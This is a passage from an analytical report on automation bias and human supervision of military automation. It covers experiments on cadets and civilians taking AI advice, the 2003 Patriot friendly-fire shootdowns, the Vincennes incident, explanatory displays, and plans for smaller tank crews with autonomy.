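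The curve counts every change of answer, including those that corrected a mistake, so it is weaker evidence about automation bias than the paper's title suggests. Another result in the paper separates corrections from new mistakes. Among participants who had done badly when practicing the task, corrections rose from around 50% to nearly 70% of the two combined as background in AI increased. So knowing more about AI may help people decide when to take advice, at least if they are unsure of themselves.

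Many participants could barely do the task. On average, they got 2.65 of the five practice aircraft right, compared with the 2.5 expected from guessing.

### West Point cadets and wrong advice

In May 2025, Kahn and colleagues gave the same task to 236 cadets at West Point, the U.S. Army's officer academy. They compared the cadets with 702 people from the earlier survey who were 25 or younger and had attended university. They looked for errors only in the easier rounds with AI advice, in which participants could see enough of the aircraft to check the advice themselves.

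| | Cadets | Civilians |
|---|---|---|
| Trials analysed | 516 | 1,592 |
| Followed wrong advice | 20 | 143 |
| Share of all trials analysed | 3.9% | 9.0% |
| Predicted share when only wrong advice counts | 8.3% | 18.2% |
| Failed to follow correct advice, as the paper counts it | 229 | 718 |
| Share of all trials analysed | 44.4% | 45.1% |

The 3.9% and 9.0% are low partly because they include trials in which the AI's advice was right, which were about half of the total. The paper's statistical model uses only the trials with wrong advice, and its predictions are about twice as high. These predictions are more useful to a commander because they give the chance that a person will switch to the wrong label when software mislabels an aircraft under these conditions, which is about one in 12 for a cadet and more than one in six for a civilian.

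The cadets did better by either measure, but it isn't clear why. They scored 77% in practice, against 52% for the civilians, and knew much more about AI. But in Kahn and colleagues' statistical model, neither practice scores nor AI background predicted errors, and the gap between the groups remained after adjusting for both. This suggests that the cadets didn't do better simply because they knew more about AI. Skill at the task could still explain some of the gap, since the practice scores were based on only five aircraft and so measured skill crudely.

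The two groups also differed in other ways. The civilians took the survey in 2022 and the cadets in 2025, after chatbots had become commonplace. Kahn and colleagues reply that identifying aircraft doesn't depend on knowledge of technology. That is true of the first answer, but the experiment measures how people respond to advice from an AI, and those responses could well have changed in three years. The civilians came from nine countries, and 57% of them were women, compared with 28% of the cadets. Fewer than half of the cadets invited completed the survey.

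Horowitz told Defense One that the results suggest training to reduce automation bias "could be effective". The results are a good reason to test such training, but the study compared cadets with civilians, not trained cadets with untrained ones. Kahn and colleagues concede that they can't prove training made the difference.

The cadets also responded more to what they read about testing. They switched in 8.5% of cases when the adviser was described as extensively tested and in 4.6% when it was described as still in training. The description made almost no difference to the civilians. The cadets' response is encouraging for an army that wants trust to rest on test records, but it helps only if testers report truthfully. In the experiment, the "tested" adviser was wrong just as often as the one in training.

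### Why the 44% is not a measure of distrust

By the paper's count, cadets and civilians were equally averse to algorithms, and both groups failed to follow correct advice far more often than they followed wrong advice. That count probably includes many trials in which nobody rejected any advice.

Kahn and colleagues define following advice as switching to it. A cadet who correctly identifies an aircraft as an enemy, and keeps that answer when the AI agrees, therefore seems to count as having rejected correct advice. The paper describes a filter that keeps only trials in which the AI contradicted the cadet's first answer, but the number of trials is too high for that. The 236 cadets each had five easier rounds, and four of the nine possible conditions involved an AI, so about 524 trials (236 × 5 × 4/9) would have included AI advice. The paper analyses 516, so it appears to include trials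 in which the AI agreed with the cadet.

The figure of 229 also seems too large to be a count of real rejections. About 258 of the 516 trials should have contained correct advice, so the cadets would have had to turn down almost nine correct recommendations in ten, yet they switched more readily when they read that the adviser was well tested.

A rough correction is to assume that the cadets' first answers were right as often as during practice. The AI would then have confirmed about 199 of them and correctly contradicted about 59. The cadets switched in 29 trials, so they rejected correct advice in about 30 of those 59, or half. By the same calculation, the AI correctly contradicted the civilians about 382 times, and they rejected its advice in about 304 of those cases, or four in five.

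These estimates depend heavily on the first answers, which were probably less accurate in the test than in practice. If the estimates are even roughly right, the cadets were better than the civilians at both accepting good advice and resisting bad advice. Kahn and colleagues could check this by counting only the trials in which correct advice contradicted a wrong first answer. Even then, as they point out, a person may keep an answer out of confidence in it rather than distrust of the machine.

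### Why the students gave way more often

Holbrook and colleagues report reversals only for trials in which the robot disagreed. Across all trials, including those in which it agreed, the students changed 30% of their answers and the online adults 35%. In the aircraft task, with human and AI advisers combined, the nine-country public changed 23% and the cadets 14%. The students still changed their answers more often, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 58% and 4%. Kahn and colleagues also give rates of 6.5% for the cadets and 11.6% for the civilians, without explaining why the two sets of figures differ, so the order of the groups is more reliable than the exact rates.

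The rest of the gap probably has several causes. Students in the drone task had only their memory of a picture that had appeared for less than a second among seven others, and they couldn't look again when the robot disagreed. In the easier aircraft rounds, participants could base their first answer on a comparison of the wings and tail with a printed guide.

The experiments also differed in how much practice they gave. Participants in the aircraft task had five practice rounds, which showed them how good they were. Those who got all five right later changed their answers on AI advice 18% of the time, compared with over 25% for those who got none right. The students had only one practice trial, in which the researchers had programmed the robot to agree with them.

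Skill can't be the whole explanation, because members of the public in the nine-country sample were close to guessing and still switched their answers less than students who were right 72% of the time. Some of the public may not have tried very hard. People who click through an online survey without reading the advice will usually leave their answers unchanged, and so will look independent in the data. Holbrook and colleagues kept only online participants who said they had taken the task seriously.

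Nobody has given both tasks to the same people, so it isn't possible to say how much each of these causes contributes.

### When the machine is nearly always right

Both tasks used advice that was wrong about half the time. No army would keep software that inaccurate, but people can trust better software too much. A 2016 review by David Lyell and Enrico Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues quote, concluded that people made significantly more automation-bias errors when automation was consistently very accurate than when its accuracy varied.

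An invented example shows how less careful checking can reduce the benefit of better software. One program mislabels 10 vehicles in 100, and its wary operator catches eight of the mistakes, so two get through. An improved program mislabels only three in 100, but the operator has relaxed and catches one, so two still get through. The army has paid for a program that makes less than a third as many errors, but it is no safer. The operator has been saved some useful effort, but anyone reading the manufacturer's figures would expect a much larger gain.

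Experience offers some protection against over-trust. *Augmentation or erosion*, a review of AI in medicine, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions from what they believed was a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, to establish the system's credibility. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 19.8% when it was wrong. For very experienced radiologists, the figures were 82.3% and 45.5%.

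The radiologists were professionals doing their usual work and could see the image themselves, yet most still made errors when the system's suggestion was wrong. Visible evidence therefore isn't enough to prevent over-trust when reading it requires judgment. An observer can check whether an aircraft's wing tip matches the guide, but a shadow on a mammogram or a warm shape under a camouflage net can look like what the software has just labelled it. The experiment doesn't show how much the ten correct suggestions contributed to the errors, since there was no comparison group without them.

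### Serving soldiers and tired operators

The largest study of military personnel found distrust. *Black Box Warfare* (2026), in the *Journal of Conflict Resolution*, tested 2,015 Israeli military personnel in two experiments using a replica of a real AI system that supports targeting decisions. According to the abstract, which the security writer Bruce Schneier reproduced on his blog, participants showed strong algorithm aversion, especially when a strike could cause heavy collateral damage. Explaining the AI's recommendations reduced this aversion. A reader commenting on Schneier (2026), *AI for Military Support*, wrote that the experiments compared AI with human analysts and that the explanations consisted of the source data behind the recommendation.

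This is much closer to a commander's work than remembering ticks and tildes. But a refusal counts as aversion only if the advice was good. A soldier who hesitates to approve a strike that may kill many civilians on a machine's recommendation alone may be careful. Explanations make soldiers more willing to accept a recommendation, but they are useful only if they help people accept the right recommendations and reject the wrong ones. Kahn and colleagues cite research in which simplistic or mentally demanding explanations made misplaced trust more likely.

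The result also seems to contradict the Israeli officer who said he approved Lavender's targets in about 20 seconds each. Both could be true, because people in an experiment know that researchers will examine their answers, and they don't have hundreds more names to review. The same person might question an AI's recommendation in a study but approve a similar one without checking it at the end of a long shift.

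*Dissociable effects of fatigue on performance and metacognition from automatic target cuing* reports an experiment on fatigue in which people looked for undersea threats with software that marked possible targets. They used the markings sensibly whether or not they were tired. The markings didn't improve their performance when they were alert. When they were tired, their detection with the markings held up, but they became more confident in their false alarms, where they mistook a harmless object for a threat. Their trust in the software also declined over the experiment, through either tiredness or use, but they went on using the markings as before.

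In October 2025, British and American defence scientists tested whether military medics would rely more on an AI built to match their own priorities in deciding whom to treat first. Pathfinder International's *Military medics trial AI to support battlefield decision-making* describes the trials. Medics might well prefer such a system, but it would tend to make the same mistakes they do, so its agreement would be a weaker check on their decisions. The same would be true of targeting software tuned to a commander's preferences.

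### Under fire

No participant in these experiments was in danger. Combat would probably increase reliance on the machine in some ways, since people in the aircraft task switched about three percentage points more often in the harder rounds. Those rounds, with less to see, are the closest to combat, but Kahn and colleagues left them out when counting the cadets' errors because nobody could tell by looking whether the advice was right. This was a sensible way to measure automation bias, though the cadets' good result therefore comes from the conditions in which advice is easiest to check.

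The rates won't transfer to a battlefield, but the conditions that produced them are a useful guide. A tank commander who can see a vehicle's turret and tracks through his own sight is in a similar position to the cadets. A drone operator who saw a blurred image that is now gone is closer to the students, and he may never find out whether he was right. An officer who receives a target from a system that has combined thousands of reports is worse off than either. Modern War Institute's *When AI Is Wrong, Will Our Leaders Know* notes that AI can process in seconds what would take trained soldiers hundreds of hours. The officer can't repeat that work before he decides, so he needs at least one piece of evidence that didn't come through the software.

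It is much harder to predict whether a commander would err towards firing or holding fire. In the drone task, people were less willing to change their answer from "civilians" than from "enemies", and the Israeli personnel were most sceptical when many civilians were at risk. Both groups leaned towards restraint, but neither faced any consequences for holding fire. A crew that expects an enemy tank to fire within seconds may be much quicker to believe a "hostile" label and slower to believe a "friendly" one.

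The drone and aircraft experiments also tested only how people respond to advice, not whether they notice an enemy when the software raises no alert. A crew under fire has little time to search for enemies the software hasn't marked, so missing them may be the more common failure in combat.

An army can measure over-trust and distrust in its own crews. In a live exercise, instructors could add some wrong labels to the software's display and remove some correct ones, both when crews are fresh and when they are tired and short of time. They should then count how often a crew gave up a correct identification because the software contradicted it, how often it kept a wrong one when the software was right, and how many unmarked enemies it missed. The wrong labels should be rare, because a crew that expects one in half the pictures will check far more carefully than it would in war.

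## How supervisors lose situational awareness, with the Patriot and Vincennes cases

Participants in the experiments on machine advice knew when they had to decide because the researchers asked them a question. An air-defence crew may watch a screen for weeks before anything happens, and then have a minute or less to decide. That is too little time to start working out who is flying where, so the crew's decision depends on how much situational awareness it has kept while the machine did the work.

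### Seeing, understanding, anticipating

The engineer Mica Endsley defined situational awareness as having three levels: perceiving, understanding and anticipating. In *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot* (2007), John Hawley calls hers the generally accepted definition. Hawley is a U.S. Army psychologist who has worked on the Patriot air-defence system on and off since the late 1970s.

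Suppose an officer in a Patriot battery is following an aircraft. At the first level, he knows it is at 18,000 feet, descending and coming towards him. At the second, he realises it is on the route friendly aircraft take home. At the third, he expects it to turn towards the runway within a minute, and he will be suspicious if it doesn't.

Automation can weaken a supervisor's ability to notice what is happening, understand it and anticipate what comes next. An officer who labels every track himself has to look at its height, speed and route, but if software does the labelling, he can read the label without checking them. He then sees a conclusion without the reasons for it, so he understands less. He also has to anticipate what both the aircraft and the software will do, and the software may change a label or fire for reasons he can't see.

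Endsley measured awareness by freezing a simulation at random moments, blanking the screens and asking the operator questions such as "Which aircraft is closest?", "Which is a threat?" and "Which will reach you first?" Researchers then compared the answers with the simulator's record. This is better than asking operators how aware they feel, since an operator who missed an aircraft doesn't know he missed it. But the method also tests memory. An officer who doesn't memorise an aircraft's height because he knows where to find it on his screen will score worse than he deserves. Some researchers therefore leave the screens on and time the operator's answers.

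### When the automation stops working

In 1995 Endsley and Esin Kiris had people make navigation decisions at five levels of automation, from deciding alone to leaving everything to an expert system, a program that applies stored rules. Then the program failed, and everyone had to decide alone. People who had left everything to the program took longer to decide than people who had worked alone from the start. They had noticed about as much but understood it less well. People who had kept part of the decision for themselves lost less awareness.

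Endsley and Kiris concluded that supervisors probably lose situational awareness mainly because they go from doing the task to watching it. If so, ordering them to watch more carefully won't help much, because they can see everything on the screen without thinking about what it means.

Linda Onnasch, Christopher Wickens and two colleagues combined the results of 18 experiments in 2014. More automation improved performance while the machine worked and, less clearly, reduced workload. When the machine failed, people who had used more automation tended to perform worse and had lower situational awareness. The harm seemed most likely once automation went beyond analysing information and began to select actions. Air-defence software does this when it recommends that the crew shoot at an aircraft instead of only labelling it.

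Greg Jamieson and Gyrd Skraaning looked for this trade-off in a realistic simulator of a nuclear plant's control room and didn't find it. Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues replied that the experiment wasn't a proper test. The disagreement matters to armed forces because many earlier experiments used simplified tasks, while a control room has trained people who work together and follow procedures. Good training might prevent some of the loss, though one simulator experiment can't establish that.

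### Boredom and lost skills

In 2004 Major General Michael Vane, commander of the Army's air-defence centre, asked the Army Research Laboratory how to make crews vigilant at the right moment. He described their job as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic". Hawley (2017) answers in *Patriot Wars* that nobody can reliably stay alert through long periods when nothing unusual happens, and that designing a system that depends on such alertness is unrealistic.

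Experience doesn't necessarily help. In *Augmentation or erosion*, very experienced radiologists resisted wrong suggestions better than beginners. But *What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* cites a 1998 study by Mosier and colleagues in which experienced pilots were more likely than inexperienced ones to miss something because the automation hadn't pointed it out. Perhaps a long career with reliable equipment makes people better at judging what they see but less likely to look for themselves.

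Skills also fade when people don't use them. The Army admitted in a briefing, quoted in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), that it had trained Patriot officers for 12 years to concentrate on ballistic missiles, and that some of the skills they needed to keep track of aircraft had "atrophied". Civil aviation has the same problem. In 2009 ice on an Air France airliner produced inconsistent speed readings, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots stalled the aircraft and crashed into the Atlantic. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024), in *AI Safety and Automation Bias*, point out that automation has made flying much safer but also leaves pilots with less practice for the rare occasions when they have to take over.

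### How Patriot crews learned to trust the system

Patriot tracks aircraft and missiles by radar and shoots them down with its own missiles. In semi-automatic mode, a person has to authorise each engagement, while in automatic mode the system fires unless a person stops it. In either mode, the crew can abort the missile in flight.

According to Hawley, engineers adapted Patriot's automatic mode from Safeguard, an anti-missile system that the United States deployed briefly in the 1970s. Safeguard was built to fight at the edge of space in a nuclear war, when people would have accepted a very high risk of mistakes. Patriot works much lower, among friendly aircraft and ambiguous radar returns. Hawley calls its software "brittle", meaning it can't handle unusual situations reliably. When the Army introduced Patriot in 1984, it told crews not to use the automatic mode.

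This changed in the 1991 Gulf War. Ballistic missiles arrive too quickly for a person to manage each step of an engagement, so crews switched to automatic mode against Iraqi Scuds. Despite reports of near misses with friendly aircraft, the Army was very pleased with the system. Scientists later disputed how many Scuds it had hit. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita report that by 2002 official guidance made automatic the default mode. Meanwhile, the Army gave crews less training and staffed them with less experienced soldiers. Hawley had warned of the likely consequences in a 1992 paper, but says it had no effect.

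### The Tornado, 22 March 2003

Late on 22 March 2003 (GMT), two British Tornados were returning from Iraq to Ali Al Salem air base in Kuwait. The Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004) summarises the British inquiry into the accident involving the second aircraft.

An aircraft's identification friend or foe equipment (IFF) answers a radio challenge with a code that marks it as friendly. The Tornado's IFF passed a check before the engines started, but the inquiry found no firm evidence that it answered any challenge during the mission. The most likely explanation is a power failure that gave the crew no warning.

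The crew of an American Patriot battery was watching for ballistic missiles when the Tornado began its descent. A symbol on their screen showed an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar, coming straight at them. They challenged it by IFF and got no answer. By the British account, they had about a minute to decide. They fired in self-defence, as their rules allowed. At 23:48, their missile hit the Tornado at just under 18,000 feet and killed both men on board.

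The symbol was wrong because the software's description of an anti-radiation missile was very broad. It covered missiles from around the world, not just those Iraq was known to have, and a descending Tornado matched it. If the crew had waited, the software would probably have changed the symbol as the aircraft's path changed.

The crew also had very little other information. Their communications equipment had not yet arrived from the United States, and they could reach battalion headquarters only through a radio relay at a neighbouring battery. They hadn't loaded the codes for a second, unencrypted form of IFF that all coalition aircraft used. The investigators called this "autonomous" operation, meaning that the battery was cut off, not that it fired by itself. They thought that with more information the crew would have been more likely to recognise a friendly aircraft with a broken IFF.

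Hawley gives a much shorter decision time, less than 10 seconds. The two figures may be measured from different moments, such as the symbol's first appearance and the point when the system was ready to fire. The difference matters because the crew might have used a minute to ask the neighbouring battery what it could see, but in ten seconds they could do little except accept or reject the label.

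There was probably a human in the loop when the Tornado was shot down, though it isn't entirely clear which mode the battery was in. The British summary describes the crew launching the missile, and Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita write that in some of the 2003 incidents the system was in semi-automatic mode and a person confirmed the wrong target.

### The F/A-18, 2 April 2003

Three days after the loss of the Tornado, a Patriot radar targeted an American F-16, and the pilot fired on the radar, FlightGlobal reports.

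Commanders had by then become more careful. They wanted a second look before any launch, so batteries left the software in automatic mode and put their launchers on standby. Hawley describes how this precaution failed on 2 April:

1. Electromagnetic interference made the system report a ballistic missile that didn't exist.
2. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He wanted to be able to fire if necessary.
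3. The batteries were still in automatic mode for ballistic missiles. As soon as a launcher was ready, it fired.
4. Near the end of its flight, the interceptor switched on its own seeker. There was no ballistic missile to find, but it found a U.S. Navy F/A-18 that was flying back to its aircraft carrier.

The pilot died. Hawley doubts that the crew knew for certain what they had hit.

The tactical director's mistake differed from the Tornado crew's in that he was wrong about his own equipment. He either didn't know that the batteries were in automatic mode or forgot under pressure. Under the standby arrangement, an order to get ready was in effect an order to fire, and only someone who remembered the mode could see that.

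An Army board recommended a reprimand for the director because he hadn't aborted the missile in flight. Hawley thinks this was unfair, because the board knew the outcome and the crews had done what the Army trained them to do. The director also wasn't the only one deceived. U.S. Central Command found that two batteries and a command centre had all mistaken the F/A-18 for an Iraqi missile, according to a press report in the AI Incident Database. Agreement between three posts is weak evidence if they all rely on similar equipment with similar weaknesses.

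### What the investigators found

Central Command blamed the Tornado's loss on the jet's failed IFF. It found that the Patriot crew had acted in "perceived self-defense" and within the rules, as DVIDS's *Probe Says Tornado Jet Downed in 'Perceived Self-Defense'* (2004) reports. The British inquiry agreed on both points, but its list of causes also included the rules themselves, the software's criteria, the crew's training, the missing communications and the planning of flight routes. The British account is more useful because an IFF set will fail again, and these other causes determine whether anyone dies when it does.

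The Defense Science Board (2005) also found that identification friend or foe (IFF) systems had performed very badly, and that this problem had been obvious from exercises for years. It criticised the lack of a shared picture between air-defence systems, and Patriot's largely automatic operation, which was suited to heavy missile attacks. In 30 days of war, Patriot engaged nine ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties.

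Those figures show how a system can look excellent and still be dangerous. Patriot shot down a friendly aircraft only about once in every 20,500 sorties, but American crews carried out just 11 engagements in total, and two of those (18%) were mistakes. The recognition software had the same problem, as it was 95% accurate but usually wrong when it raised a flag.

The Army's own board blamed training that relied on "rote drills". Crews got good at set procedures and believed this made them ready for combat. The board concluded that Patriot was too lethal for crews with such limited training. Hawley found that earlier tests had shown the system sometimes misidentified tracks. The Army had assumed that operators would catch these errors, but nobody had tested whether they could.

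The Patriot crew that shot down the Tornado was awake, saw the symbol, checked the IFF and reacted in time. The crew lacked the second level of awareness, an understanding of why the symbol had appeared and what else it could mean. General Vane's complaint about a lack of vigilance doesn't quite fit this case, because more alertness would only have helped the crew fire sooner.

*Hands on the Trigger* (2026), a paper by the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that brittleness and opacity are design problems, and that the conditions for oversight are largely fixed once a weapon is in service. Hawley also traces the shootdowns to decisions that engineers, trainers and commanders made years earlier. But some of the causes came later, and the way an army uses a weapon can ruin even a good design. People in the field sent a battery to war without its communications equipment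 and invented the standby arrangement.

The Army now trains crews on incidents like those of 2003, teaches them how to question the system's labels, and has added checks before a launch. Even so, similar errors were common in a test of improved software a few years after the war. Hawley wrote in 2017 that these errors still occurred when a test departed from the script, that training was hardly any longer than before, and that soldiers moved to other jobs before they became really proficient.

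### The Vincennes, 3 July 1988

The cruiser USS Vincennes had Aegis, a naval system that tracks targets with a powerful radar and can engage them automatically. On the morning of 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian boats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that the Iranian air force also used. The crew had reason to be nervous, because an Iraqi jet had hit another American ship, the USS Stark, the year before, and intelligence suggested that an attack might come that weekend.

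The airliner was climbing on a normal route to Dubai. According to the ship's recorded data, Aegis tracked the climb correctly and received a transponder code of the kind civilian aircraft use. But sailors in the ship's command centre reported an Iranian F-14 fighter descending towards them. The captain decided to fire less than four minutes after hearing of a possible threat. The ship's missiles killed all 290 people on the airliner about seven minutes after it took off.

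The Navy's investigators thought that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data had probably played a large part. Somebody called the contact an F-14 early on, and people then interpreted what they saw to fit. The display made this easier because the large screens didn't show the aircraft's altitude. To work out whether it was climbing or descending, a sailor had to read the altitude as a number on a smaller display and compare it with earlier readings, which is much harder during a gun battle.

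Writers disagree about what kind of error this was. In their study of West Point cadets, Kahn and colleagues treat it as algorithm aversion: Aegis identified a civilian airliner, and the crew rejected that identification in favour of their own judgment. Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita (2024) say more cautiously that the crew did not seem to recognise the information. The cautious version fits the inquiry better. People have to take in advice before they can reject it, and the sailors who reported a descent seem to have believed the system showed one. If so, telling them to trust Aegis more would have made no difference, because they thought they were already relying on it.

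### Two ways of running similar machines

Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita compare Patriot and Aegis because the two systems can do nearly the same things but the Army and the Navy run them differently.

| | Patriot | Aegis |
|---|---|---|
| Identifying tracks | By hand, or by one automatic mode | By hand, or by three automatic functions that sailors can switch on separately |
| Firing without approval | Possible, and a person can stop it | Possible, and a person can stop it |
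| Preferred practice | Automatic engagement was the default in 2002 | People decide, and several sailors help to identify each track |
| Message of the training | React quickly and trust the system | Parts of the system may fail |
| Best-known failure | Crews acted on wrong labels | A crew misread correct data |

Aegis gives its users more ways than Patriot does to divide the work between people and software. A captain can let the software filter out false tracks caused by weather while his sailors identify the rest. Hawley complains that Patriot's automatic mode is mostly all or nothing and gives operators few chances to influence what the software does next. The Army later decided that two people in a van were no longer enough and tested a larger command post, similar to the one on an Aegis ship. More people can bring more knowledge to a decision, but they can also repeat each other's mistakes,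 as the crew of the Vincennes did.

The comparison rests on one disaster at sea and a few weeks of war on land, which is far too little evidence to tell which approach is safer. The Navy manual that Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita quote as evidence of a sceptical culture dates from 1991, so it doesn't show how the Vincennes crew had trained.

The manual also shows that scepticism doesn't always lead to restraint. It warns that IFF equipment may be faulty and tells sailors to get more aircraft to look at an unidentified contact. But if time is short and the right reply doesn't come, they must assume the contact is an enemy. A sailor who followed this advice exactly might have shot down the Tornado too.

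### Neither more trust nor less

Neither more trust nor less works as a general rule for crews. The obvious lesson after the Tornado was to trust Patriot less, but after the Vincennes it might have been to trust Aegis more.

If the American Patriot crews had refused to fire on anything in 2003, they would have saved two aircraft and three lives but let through nine ballistic missiles. Something similar nearly happened after the second shootdown, when the Air Force barred the batteries from firing, even in self-defence, unless an Air Force controller approved the shot. Hawley points out that there is often no time to ask for approval to fire at a ballistic missile, so the decision more or less took Patriot out of the war. Luckily, Iraq fired no more missiles at the areas Patriot protected.

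Hawley also warns that operators who distrust the automation may interfere too much when many missiles arrive at once. In some tasks a person should not interfere at all. Kahn (2025), in *The Myth of the Human-in-the-Loop and the Reality of Cognitive Offloading*, gives the example of an F/A-18 catapulted from an aircraft carrier. Pilots following the flight manual keep their hands off the stick and watch closely, because the computer sets the angle of climb better than they can.

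That instruction works because the catapult launch is the same every time, whereas Patriot's job changed from one track to the next. A crew could reasonably let it act alone against a missile that several sensors had followed since launch, but should have been much more doubtful about a single unconfirmed track among returning aircraft. To tell these cases apart, the crew had to know what the label was based on, and the screen in 2003 didn't make that easy to see.

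### Displays that show the machine's reasons

The main remedy researchers have tried is transparency, which here means a display that explains what the machine is doing and what it expects to happen. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the Army Research Laboratory based their version on Endsley's three levels. It first shows the machine's goal and current action, then its reasons, and finally its prediction and how uncertain that prediction is.

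For the Tornado, such a display might have read: "Engage as anti-radiation missile. Descending towards battery, no IFF reply. Also fits an aircraft landing at Ali Al Salem. Only this radar is tracking it." For the F/A-18, it could have read: "Automatic mode. Launchers will fire when ready." Both messages are invented. The first assumes that the software had the airfield's location, but the second needed only information that the system already had.

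Joseph Mercado and colleagues tested the idea in 2016. Each participant directed a group of uncrewed vehicles, and a software agent recommended a first and a second plan for every mission. Participants used three versions of the display. The simplest showed the basic plan, the next added the agent's reasons, and the fullest also showed its predictions and uncertainty. In three of every eight missions, the first choice was wrong because the agent lacked information that the participant had, such as a piece of intelligence or what the commander wanted.

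Participants made better use of the agent's advice as the display became more transparent, without taking longer or having a higher workload. The result is encouraging, and the type of error was realistic, since a commander often knows things the software doesn't. But participants also trusted the agent more, even though it was wrong just as often with every display. The extra trust did no visible harm here because they had also become better at spotting mistakes, but it might do harm with a machine whose mistakes are harder to spot.

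Other experiments found that transparency slows operators down. In 2014 Tove Helldin and colleagues gave fighter pilots different displays for classifying targets. The pilots were most often right, and trusted the system most, when they saw the software's suggestion together with the sensor values behind it. But they took longer than with plain text and no suggestion, and reported a slightly higher workload. The delay is worth accepting when a pilot has a minute to spare, but such a display could be useless to a Patriot crew with ten seconds.

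Explanations can also make people believe a wrong answer. Gagan Bansal and colleagues (2021) had people judge product reviews and answer law-school test questions with help from an AI. When the AI gave explanations, people were more likely to accept its answers, whether or not they were right. In 2023 Sarah Jabbour and colleagues tested hospital clinicians with a deliberately biased diagnostic model, which lowered their accuracy by 11.3 percentage points. When the model also highlighted the parts of the X-ray it had used, their accuracy still fell by 9.1 points, and the small improvement could have been due to chance. Few clinicians understood the highlighting well enough to see that the model was biased.

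These results probably differ because Mercado's participants could check the agent's reasons against facts they had from another source, while the clinicians saw a highlighted patch and had to guess what it meant. An officer can test "No IFF reply, descending" by asking whether a friendly aircraft might do the same, but he would have to take "Missile, 94% confidence" on trust because it gives no reason.

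Extra information can also make supervision harder. In *Human–Machine Interfaces in Autonomous Weapon Systems*, written for the United Nations' disarmament research institute, Puscas (2022) warns that displays explaining how an AI works make the interface more complex, which can weaken human control. The Air France pilots' computer warned them of the stall, but it gave so many other alerts that they couldn't make sense of them.

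A weapon's display should therefore always show the mode, what the next order will cause and any evidence against the label, and keep the longer explanation for when the crew has time to read it. Testers should freeze the simulation just before a launch and ask the crew what the system is about to do. If the crew can't answer, the testers should redesign the display before they blame the crew.

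## Tank crews working with automated gunnery and robotic vehicles

A tank crew works inside a vehicle that the enemy is trying to hit, often with friendly vehicles a few hundred metres to either side, whereas a Patriot crew works in a parked van, usually many kilometres from the aircraft on its screens. Armies now want to replace one or two members of the tank crew with machinery and software, and some also want robotic vehicles to drive ahead of the tank.

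### Fewer people under the armour

Armour is heavy, so a tank with fewer people to protect can be lighter. The loader of an Abrams needs room in the turret to handle shells. In *Army unveils Roush-built tank prototype at auto show* (Wells, 2026), Brigadier General Troy Denomy says an autoloader lets the Army take people out of the turret altogether, so the turret can be smaller and the tank can survive more. The Army wants the new M1E3 to weigh about 60 tons, against 78 for the current version, El Cronista reports, though the design also includes a new engine and suspension. A smaller crew also means fewer deaths if the enemy destroys the tank, and 12 soldiers can crew four tanks instead of three.

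Some tanks have had crews of three since Soviet designers began fitting autoloaders in the 1960s. The U.S. Army is taking the bigger step of trying a crew of two in the XM30, the planned replacement for the Bradley, an infantry carrier with a crew of three. According to The Vanguard USA's *XM30 Bradley replacement prototypes reach Army testers*, both competing designs seat a commander and a driver side by side, and cameras show them and the infantry everything around the vehicle. Portal Obronny's *General Dynamics prezentuje Wolf XM30* (2026) reports that in one of the designs, the Wolf, the commander is also the gunner.

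| Job | Abrams, crew of four | M1E3, crew of three | Wolf XM30, crew of two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loading | Loader | Autoloader | Automatic cannon |
| Driving | Driver | Driver | Driver |
| Searching | Everyone; the loader watches the rear | Three people, with cameras | Two people, with cameras |
| Aiming and firing | Gunner | Gunner, by remote control | Commander, by remote control |
| Deciding to attack | Commander | Commander | Commander |

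Without a loader, the crew has one person fewer to watch the rear, stand guard at night or help repair a broken track. Removing the gunner also removes a check, since in an Abrams two people look at the target before the shot. In the Wolf, one person would identify the target, decide whether to shoot and fire, while also directing the driver and answering the radio. Software could provide a second check on the target, but a gunner can also say that something looks wrong and explain why.

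Colonel Ryan Howell, who manages the M1E3 program, said at the tank's unveiling that the Army has no good models of how three people with screens and gaming controls will fight in it. The Army plans to find out by giving prototypes to soldiers.

### Where the programmes stand

The Congressional Research Service's *The Army's XM-30 Mechanized Infantry Combat Vehicle* (2026) covers the XM30 up to mid-October. The Army used to call it the Optionally Manned Fighting Vehicle because a commander is meant to be able to send it out with nobody inside. In February 2026, Army leaders declined to sign the decision that would have moved it into full development. They have since put it on a faster prototyping path, and the Army expects to choose between General Dynamics and American Rheinmetall in late spring or June 2027. The Vanguard USA reports that soldiers at Fort Hood, Texas, will evaluate the vehicles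 until about February or March, and that the Army may choose neither.

Sampson (2026), in *American Rheinmetall delivers its first prototype to replace Bradley Fighting Vehicle*, writes that engineers will continue technical tests on some prototypes while soldiers train on others. This saves time, but soldiers may first use the equipment while it still has faults. In Lee and Moray's experiments, people who first used a machine when it was unreliable continued to trust it less after it improved.

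The same division will test the M1E3. Defense Daily's *Army To Begin Testing M1E3 Abrams This Summer* (2026) names Anduril and Applied Intuition as the companies developing the tank's autonomy. The M1E3 reportedly carries AI that helps the crew detect threats and identify targets (Task & Purpose, *1st Cavalry Division soldiers will get the Army's newest tank*).

The robotic escorts have done worse, and the Army has cancelled the programme to develop them. Congressional Research Service's *The Army's Robotic Combat Vehicle (RCV) Program* (2025) explains that the Army wanted them to scout ahead, guard the flanks of armoured units and deter ambushes. Operators would control them from inside crewed vehicles, and the Army hoped that one person might eventually handle several. In August 2025 it asked companies about a commercial replacement, as Defense Daily's *Army Pursuing New Unmanned Ground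 Commercial Robotic Vehicle Effort* reports. Shephard Media's *A medium UGV market emerges as the US weighs up its options* reports more progress with robots that carry equipment. The trials of armed escorts described below used technology from the cancelled programme, but any successor will raise the same questions about its crews.

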